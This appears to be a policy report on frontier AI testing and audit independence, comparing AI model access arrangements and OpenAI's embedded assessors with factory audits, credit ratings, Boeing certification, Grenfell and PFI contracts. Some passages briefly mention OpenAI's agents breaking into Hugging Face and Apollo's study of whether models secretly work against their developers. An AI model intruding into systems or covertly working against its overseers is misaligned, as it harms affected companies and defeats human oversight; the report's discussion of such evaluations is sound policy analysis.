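The reporting doesn't connect the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 with any British plan to regulate. The episode shows that a foreign government can interrupt access, but it isn't evidence that developers use access to bargain over rules.

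### The case for voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary access is that it is faster. In spring 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, British ministers warned companies about it. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* reported AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. The European Commission's power to demand access to models didn't apply until that August.

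Cooperation can also make the tests better. A developer that wants the tester to succeed can explain which tools and prompts get the best performance from a model. That kind of help is hard to compel by legal order, even if an order can secure the weights and a working connection. In a parliamentary answer, Narayan (2026) credited close collaboration with enabling the exchange of information, and said that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that it suggests mitigations to the companies. As the minister responsible for AISI, he has an interest in presenting the arrangement well, and a count of models doesn't show how thoroughly AISI tested each one.

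Developers may also be more candid with a tester that can't fine them. But a tester that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, and outsiders can't check advice it gives the developer privately.

De Zoete defended the arrangement by writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which concedes that AISI does not test every model. Missing one may not matter much if AISI has tested a closely related model, and it had already seen an earlier Mythos, but it would matter a lot if the missing model were the one that had made the jump. AISI could at least buy access to a model on general sale and test the public version, but Mythos 5.1 was available only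 to approved partners. Voluntary access is therefore least dependable for the restricted models that governments have most reason to worry about.

### Who directs the American testers

CAISI kept its access to models throughout 2026 but lost much of its independence. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the new executive order. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements, though the agreements themselves apparently continued.

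This account relies on unnamed sources, but it explains the centre's silence better than deference to developers does. OpenAI was lobbying officials to preserve the centre's powers at the time. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worried instead that an overzealous testing process under any agency could slow model releases. So industry interests may still have had some influence, though through the White House rather than the access agreements.

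The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in dispute with the company, so his removal is a poor example of a government protecting its testers from industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the institute under Biden, later joined Anthropic without comparable controversy. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

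By October the centre had its new name, CAISSI, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The report, which relays an article in The Information, dates White House influence over the centre to about April, when the Commerce Secretary invited both men to help manage it. If that is right, they helped run the centre before it stopped publishing.

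The White House attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could run more tests and publish none of the results.

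For later regulation, the halt on publication may matter more than who the staff report to, because legislators can't use test results they never see. None of the public summaries of the American agreements mentions a duty for CAISI to publish, so Congress would need to create one or demand the results itself.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The contributions of up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain will go to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the contributions are as follows:

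| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to Gemini and scientific models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

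The lab will first try to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will use the donors' models as research tools. Testing whether those models could help someone make a pathogen remains AISI's job, and the government pays for that separately. The same spending package gives AISI an extra £120 million, according to Reid. If OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew their credits, the lab's work would suffer, but Britain's evaluations could continue.

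The two kinds of work partly overlap. The lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, and researchers who use a model on dangerous biology every day will learn a lot about what it can do. The government hasn't said whether the lab may pass such findings to AISI or publish them. A donor might reasonably want to see them first, and the terms of use for the credits could give it that right.

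The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities. The government hasn't named the members, so "industry" could include the donors. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the announcement also gave no director, site, start date or period for the public money. So it is too early to judge how independent the lab will be. The most useful details would be whether a donor can withdraw its credits early, how much notice it must give, and whether it gets a say in what the lab studies.

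One planned activity does touch on regulation, as the lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator and inform its rules for medicines designed with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a commercial interest in those rules if their models were used to design drugs. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, which the regulator could handle by also taking advice from others.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic has raised questions about how close the government is to the donors. Clifford chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency, until he resigned. Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to ministers asking them to publish their assessment of the move and to say whether they would review the rules on such moves. He asked for a reply by 11 September. In October Clifford welcomed the new lab on Anthropic's behalf. There is no public evidence that he arranged the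 gift or that it came with conditions.

### What it would cost to replace the credits

At the donors' valuation, replacing everything would cost up to £200 million, raising the lab's public cost from £100 million to as much as £300 million. The real cost is likely to be lower, because people use more of a free service than they would buy and some of the work could move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

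Suppose the full £200 million is spread evenly over four years and both companies withdraw after two, so the lab loses £100 million of credits. If it had to pay, it might want only 60% as much use, worth £60 million. If half of that use could move to open-weight models at a quarter of the price, the lab would pay £30 million to a commercial developer and £7.5 million to run the open models. Rebuilding software and rechecking results might add £5 million, bringing the total to £42.5 million. These assumptions are invented, and the total depends most on how well the open models do the work. If they were useless, it would be £65 million.

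A cost of £42.5 million would be a serious problem for a lab with £100 million of public money, but much less of one for the Treasury, which has just announced more than £600 million for AI security. Saving that sum would be an odd reason for a minister to delay a law on frontier models, though the embarrassment of losing two famous partners might matter more than the money.

Having two donors also reduces the risk, because if only one left over a new rule, the lab could move much of its work to the other. Computing power would be easier to replace than model credits, because the lab could run anyone's models on it. OpenAI's contribution includes some computing power, but the announcement doesn't specify how much. Nvidia separately pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research in October, and researchers could presumably use much of that with any models they chose.

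Trusted access may be the one part of this support that money can't replace. A biodefence lab, for example, may need models that refuse fewer requests about dangerous pathogens. If a donor withdrew permission to use such a model, the lab would need another developer willing to grant it. A US order like the one in June could also cut the lab off from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at once, even if the companies wanted to keep providing access.

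## Evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor

When a law or pledge requires a developer to have an audit, the developer usually picks and pays the auditor. This can affect later regulation even though the state has signed no contract. Legislators rely partly on audit reports to decide whether they need a stricter rule, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to make those reports reassuring. Other industries have worked this way for decades, and some of them provide good evidence of the results.

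### An experiment with factory audits

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment that four economists ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, the state had required its dirtier factories to commission a yearly audit, in which the auditor measured pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but the plants hired and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so presumably many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

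The study covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

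The colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of audits there falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, probably because a plant that passes by a wide margin attracts more suspicion. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Their pollution readings were also 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed at least half of the average gap between audits and rechecks.

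Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more truthfully at the plants that didn't choose or pay them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, average plant pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports gave those plants the strongest reason to cut pollution.

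The old audits had undermined regulation even though the rules stayed in place. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't acting on them, but the court refused.

The improvement can't be attributed to any single change, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but they argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor on a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the work. Rechecks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in clients. And a randomly assigned auditor on the old fee couldn't have afforded to take the samples. The evidence therefore doesn't show that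 a government would get the same results by copying only the central pool.

The experiment was short and paid auditors nearly double the going rate. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety, because auditors can measure it and compare the result with a legal limit, while two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer's internal controls are adequate. Gujarat's regulator did replace the old system, however, adopting random assignment of auditors in 2015, after the results came out.

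### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Better corporate finances can't explain this, because they would have raised Moody's ratings too.

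The average rise in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a rating category. In a summary of their study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if payment caused the rise.

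The comparison assumes that Moody's kept its own standards steady, and it covers only two agencies half a century ago. It also doesn't show whether the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers, finding that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. But an agency can rank bonds in the right order and still grade them all too generously. That would matter a lot for AI safety, where the question is much more often whether a model passes than whether it is safer than another.

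Investors can want generous ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so an upgrade lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer has less to gain from a good result, which may not be true of a government that has promised its voters an AI boom.

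### Boeing's certifiers

Aircraft certification is a more extreme case, because the people doing the checking worked for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, but it has long delegated part of the work to manufacturers' employees. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they reported to its engineers. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system in which the company selected them and they reported to its managers. Boeing paid their salaries under both systems.

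Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. An FAA office with around 45 staff oversaw about 1,500 representatives.

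The committee named several other causes. Boeing was rushing to catch up with a new Airbus model. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to play down new software. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would react within seconds, and the company removed MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. Those managers were public employees, so taking certification back into government wouldn't have removed all the pressure.

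In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the transport secretary considered the delegation system effective and recommended improving it.

Boeing is also one of the clearest examples of dependence. After the second crash, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it passed a law that required the FAA to approve the engineers whom manufacturers select and penalised companies for interfering with them. Dependence seems to have ruled out abolishing delegation, but it didn't prevent substantial reform within two years of the crash.

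### The certificates for Grenfell Tower's cladding

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the building through cladding panels with a flammable plastic core, killing 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, discusses at length the private bodies that had tested and certified the materials.

The British Board of Agrément sold certificates to manufacturers, and builders relied on them. Arconic had fire test results showing that its panels performed much worse when folded into the box-like shape later used at Grenfell. It kept those results from the board, whose certificate made the panels look better than they were. The board later asked for more fire test data but didn't insist when Arconic failed to supply it. The Grenfell inquiry blamed the board's incompetence and its habit of accommodating customers.

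The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that ministers privatised in 1997, tested products for manufacturers. The insulation company Celotex failed one large fire test there, then passed the next after adding fire-resistant boards in critical places. It marketed the insulation without mentioning the boards. The inquiry found that BRE staff were complicit and concluded that BRE had at times put its relationships with customers ahead of the integrity of its tests.

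Payment by manufacturers was one of many causes. The inquiry accused Arconic, Celotex and a third manufacturer, Kingspan, of systematic dishonesty. It also criticised the architects, the contractors, the landlord and the local council's building inspectors. It found that ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation had led the responsible department to delay or ignore matters on which lives depended.

In 2001 the department paid BRE to test panels with the same kind of plastic core, and they burned violently. The department neither published the result nor tightened the rules on the panels. No manufacturer paid for that test, but the department controlled the report. CAISI's unpublished assessments carry a similar risk that warnings will be withheld or ignored, even though no developer pays for them.

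The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over certification and that certificates include all the supporting test results. The government accepted most of its recommendations in February 2025 but declined to let the regulator issue certificates, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a product would be in an awkward position if the product later failed. An AI regulator that ran its own tests would face less of a conflict if it didn't certify models as safe.

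### Audit levels and independence rules for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the fullest proposal for AI audits. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and four AI Assurance Levels would describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

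At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or at level 4, where an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

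Several of the proposed independence rules address problems from the older cases. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft without influencing its conclusions. A nonprofit overseer, modelled on the body that supervises American company auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

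How auditors are paid is the least settled part of the proposal. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer but would let audits start without them. That may be sensible if waiting would mean no audits for several years. But standard terms and disclosure resemble the safeguards that existed on paper but failed in Gujarat, so regular rechecks would be a valuable addition.

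Auditors and companies could publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator. The public would then see less than the Grenfell inquiry recommended for building products, though secrecy is easier to justify for a dangerous AI capability than for a failed fire test.

### OpenAI's four assessors

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, which can be compared with these rules. The terms gave the company a great deal of control. Assessors needed its written approval before publishing anything, and the contracts treated findings from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered every assessor money or free use of its models, which some declined, and never made payment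 depend on the result. An assessor could still worry about whether OpenAI would hire it again.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay too, and it is reasonable if it has a firm limit.

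On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

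Apollo has the most detailed public terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. That is a clear improvement on the 2025 terms. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

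The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment still depends on agreement about what it will cover. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks like ordinary contracting, and notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

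Critics have focused on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

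OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. But OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily, and when a company chooses its assessor, the two end up bargaining over access. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, remembers auditors negotiating for small improvements after Altman had made his promise. An assessor who pushes too hard may not get a second assignment, and Transluce and METR are both discussing one.

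GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Projects of six weeks or four months fall well short of that. A legislature should be careful about treating these projects as proof that it doesn't need to act, especially since nobody is auditing compliance.

### Audits under the White House Accord and state laws

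OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord calls for outside audits, internal controls and a board committee. Its reported terms do not take the choice of auditor away from the companies.

The Illinois law, SB 315, bans financial interests but doesn't assign auditors or pool their fees, so its structure is close to the one that failed in Gujarat. Unlike a small textile plant, an AI developer has a reputation with customers and investors and must publish part of the result. Those pressures may keep auditors more honest, although Boeing also had a reputation to protect.

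Two California bills focus on the auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, lets the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer gains a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models cause. The attorney general can revoke a licence, which is a stronger check than Illinois has. But the legal defence makes a certificate more valuable, and developers can choose which licensed body to approach. Fazeli argues that ratings become inflated when regulation attaches benefits to them, whoever pays, and the same could happen to these certificates.

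The defence could also make later regulation harder. Developers that had paid for certification would probably resist a bill that removed the protection, and the certifying bodies would lose business. Both could lobby against the bill without having a contract with the state.

AB 1405, as the California Assembly passed it in 2025, is more modest. It requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and it lets the public report misconduct. A register like this would help any later system, since a regulator that wants to assign auditors needs a list of them.

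The table compares the arrangements. Who pays isn't always public, so some entries are inferences.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI, which normally offers payment | Apollo, after any redactions for confidentiality |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not OpenAI, if METR keeps to its policy on funding | METR, under OpenAI's publication protocol |
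| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | Transluce, except on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Apparently each company | Presumably each company | No known duty to publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must release a summary or redacted copy |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | Certifying body, in yearly reports to the state |
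| California AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it | Left to the law that requires the audit | Left to the same law | Auditor reports to the developer; other laws may require more |

In none of these does a public body assign the auditor to the developer.

### Can such a small field separate auditors from developers?

The usual reply is that there aren't enough qualified people. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. METR says it takes no money from those developers, but it has personal ties to them. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who METR says joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended.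 An Anthropic employee also left to join METR.

Even *Frontier AI Auditing* shows how small the field is. Its many authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations OpenAI later brought in. This overlap doesn't make the paper's rules wrong, and several of them would make those organisations' work harder. But a strict ban on past ties could disqualify most of the people who know how to write such rules.

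Random assignment has the same difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A regulator assigning an auditor to OpenAI today might have only a few candidates, and a rule barring anyone who had worked for OpenAI in the past year would exclude all four current assessors. Some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies and would look elsewhere. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but a firm new to frontier models might miss dangers that METR would find, and it would also have its own commercial ties.

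The shortage of qualified auditors is a much weaker argument against changing how they are paid. Developers could pay a fixed levy into a pool, and a regulator could assign one of the few available auditors and set the fee. The auditor might still have former colleagues at the company, but the company couldn't dismiss the auditor or withhold the next contract. METR's policy shows that an evaluator can refuse developers' money, as long as philanthropists or the state fund it instead.

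Audits may also be easier to recheck for AI than for factories. Pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model for someone else to test later. If the second tester gets the model to do something dangerous that the auditor missed, the auditor's work was inadequate. If the second tester also finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence about the quality of the audit.

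AI audits would need to be rechecked more often than audits in Gujarat were. An auditor there who filed five false readings, each with a 20% chance of being rechecked, had about a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). At the same rate, an AI auditor who reached one false conclusion about one developer would face a risk of only 20%. But there are so few frontier developers that a government testing body, or an evaluator it pays, could recheck part of every audit. It would need access to the saved models, which Britain and the United States can't yet demand.

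## What guaranteed-payment contracts did to later decisions in public services

Evaluation contracts are so new, and mostly so small, that no later government is known to have paid to get out of one. Governments have decades of experience with much longer contracts for schools, hospitals, roads and parking, and auditors have examined many of them. Several obstructed a later policy, and the records often show what it cost to remove the obstacle.

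### How Britain's Private Finance Initiative works

Under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which got its name in 1992, British public bodies obtained facilities such as schools, hospitals and roads without paying up front. Investors set up a company for each project. The company borrowed about 90% of the cost, and its shareholders put in the rest. Once the facility was ready, the public body began paying the company an annual "unitary charge", usually for 25 to 30 years. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in its briefing *PFI and PF2* (2018) that the charge covers debt and interest, returns to shareholders, maintenance and sometimes services such as cleaning. At least part of the charge rises with inflation.

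Guidance from NISTA, the government's infrastructure authority, explains that the charge depends on the building's availability and the company's performance, so the public body pays less if the company does a poor job. But a building is available if people could use it, whether or not anyone does. A company that keeps an empty school in good repair is still paid. In effect, the state guarantees payment even if its own plans change.

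In early 2018 there were 716 PFI deals, including a few under a slightly revised version called PF2. They cost £10.3 billion in 2016–17, and public bodies still owed £199 billion, with payments running into the 2040s. The National Audit Office found that 85% of the annual bill came from deals that officials had agreed more than ten years earlier.

PFI at first relieved the health department's budget but later began to restrict it. In its first 12 years of using PFI, the department gained about £0.9 billion a year of extra investment, £0.5 billion more than it paid in charges. Later it signed few new deals but owed over £2 billion a year on the old ones. Some hospital trusts had no PFI deals, while others paid charges of as much as 20% of turnover and had to find any savings almost entirely in the rest of their budgets.

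Small changes were expensive too. One council wanted about £60,000 of extra building work at a PFI school, but fees from the company and its lenders raised the bill to over £100,000. The company later agreed to reduce some of the fees. A hospital in Romford cut its charge by around 2%, partly by serving one hot meal a day instead of two. A national drive for savings reduced future charges by only about 1%.

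A public body that ends a standard PFI contract early has to repay the outstanding debt and usually compensate the shareholders. Many companies had also fixed their interest rates with a swap, a financial contract that is costly to break if rates have since fallen. Companies in 33 of the 75 largest deals disclosed swaps, and breaking them would have added £2.3 billion to the £10 billion of debt. Nine of the ten departments that answered said they would be interested in buying out deals if they had the money and it was good value. Transport for London ended three deals, with reported savings of £476 million. It was helped by break clauses that most PFI contracts lack.

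In October 2018 the government announced that it would stop using PFI, but existing contracts stayed in place, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020). About six years later, annual charges were still about as high as ever. Public bodies paid £10.7 billion in 2024–25, with another £128 billion to come, according to official figures reported by the law firm Beale & Co.

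### Empty schools that councils still pay for

In March 2014 Parklands High School in Liverpool had 198 pupils and 916 places, according to *Parklands High School set to close* (Liverpool Express, 2014). The council planned to close it that August. By 2018 the building was empty and the council was paying around £4 million a year for it. The National Audit Office estimated that payments from 2017–18 to the end of the contract in 2027–28 would total £47 million if nothing changed. The school had cost about £24 million to build. Its owner told Schools Week that the council could terminate the contract but would have to pay the balance of the remaining term.

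The council closed Parklands, a school that few families wanted, despite the contract, and later councils bore the cost. Not all of the £47 million was due to PFI, because a council that had borrowed the money itself would still owe some of the debt. But that council could have stopped paying for most of the maintenance, and could have sold or reused the site without negotiating with anyone.

A contract complicated a later decision more directly in Kirklees, Yorkshire. Almondbury High School closed with more than ten years left on its PFI contract. In October 2021 councillors approved talks to end the agreement so that they could build a £21 million special school on the site. Schools Week's *Councils still paying PFI bills for closed schools* reports that about three years later the council was still trying to remove Almondbury from the contract, under which the annual charge had been £657,000.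 The company had reduced its fees, pupils from another school had used the building for a year, and the swimming pool stayed open. The new school had reached only the pre-planning stage. Public building projects are often slow anyway, so the contract may explain only part of the delay.

The same investigation found a case in which the education department paid to end PFI contracts that stood in the way of a reform. In 2006 the department wanted two struggling schools in the London borough of Merton to become academies, which are state schools outside council control, but the organisations that ran academies didn't want to take on the contracts. The department can no longer say how much it paid to terminate them, because it deletes financial records after seven years. The reform went ahead because a national department could afford a payment that might have been too large for a council.

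### Chicago's parking meters

In December 2008 Chicago leased its 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years. The company paid $1.157 billion up front and collects the parking fees, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters* (2009). The council approved the deal in two days without seeing the full contract, and only five of its 50 members voted against it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The great sell-off* (2009) reports.

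*Description of City's Reserved Powers Under the Parking Meter Concession* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2012) reviews the powers over parking that the city kept. The city can still remove a metered space for a bus or cycle lane, but it generally has to compensate the company for the lost revenue or offset the loss, for example by adding metered spaces elsewhere. This is close to Justice Souter's reading of the thrift agreements, under which a government may change its rules but has to pay for the damage.

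In 2009 the inspector general estimated that the meters were worth about $2.13 billion over the life of the lease, or roughly $59,000 per space. At that rate, a rough calculation suggests that a bus lane that permanently removed 100 average spaces would have cost the company revenue worth nearly $6 million. The actual bill would depend on the location, the contract's formula and any replacement spaces. A sum that size wouldn't stop a mayor determined to build the lane, but it could easily persuade a planner to choose another street, and there may be no record of that choice.

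The inspector general concluded that the city had received $974 million less than the meters were worth. That figure assumes the city would have charged drivers as much as the company was allowed to. Mayor Richard Daley argued that it never would have. Rates hadn't gone up for 20 years, and the meters brought in only about $20 million a year, according to Streetsblog LA's *Chicago Pays the Price for Parking Privatization* (2009). At a discount rate of 5%, $20 million a year for 75 years has a present value of about $390 million, so the company's payment looks generous if rates would otherwise have stayed frozen. The meters' value to the city was probably between that amount and the inspector general's estimate, since a city short of money would surely have raised its parking fees at some point in those 75 years.

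By 2022 an audit by the accounting firm KPMG had found that the company had recovered its whole investment plus $502.5 million, with 61 years of the lease left, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory on the City's Monitoring of Concessionaire MWBE Compliance* (2024). That comparison overstates the profit because it treats a dollar received in 2021 as equal to one paid in 2009.

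### A toll road that kept a freeway narrow

State Route 91 connects Riverside and Orange counties in southern California. In 1989 the state authorised a private company to build toll lanes down the middle of it. The lanes cost $135 million, according to OCTA's *91 Express Lanes Factsheet*, and opened in December 1995. The company was to operate them for 35 years.

California had no money for roads when it negotiated the deal for the 91 Express Lanes. Toll road operators argued that improving the free lanes would take away their customers, as the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Set to Buy Tollway Along 91* explains. The state therefore accepted a non-compete clause that protected a zone 1.5 miles wide on each side of the road. The clause would have lasted until 2030, according to Vranjes (2003), in *Orange County Purchases 91 Express Lanes Toll Road*.

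Accounts differ on how strict the clause was. The Federal Highway Administration's *91 Express Lanes* says it prohibited extra capacity on the free lanes. OCTA's *Completed SR-91 Project Cuts Through Congestion for Motorists* says public agencies could improve the freeway if they compensated the company for lost tolls. If the second account is right, the state was in a similar position to Chicago's, but still didn't widen the road.

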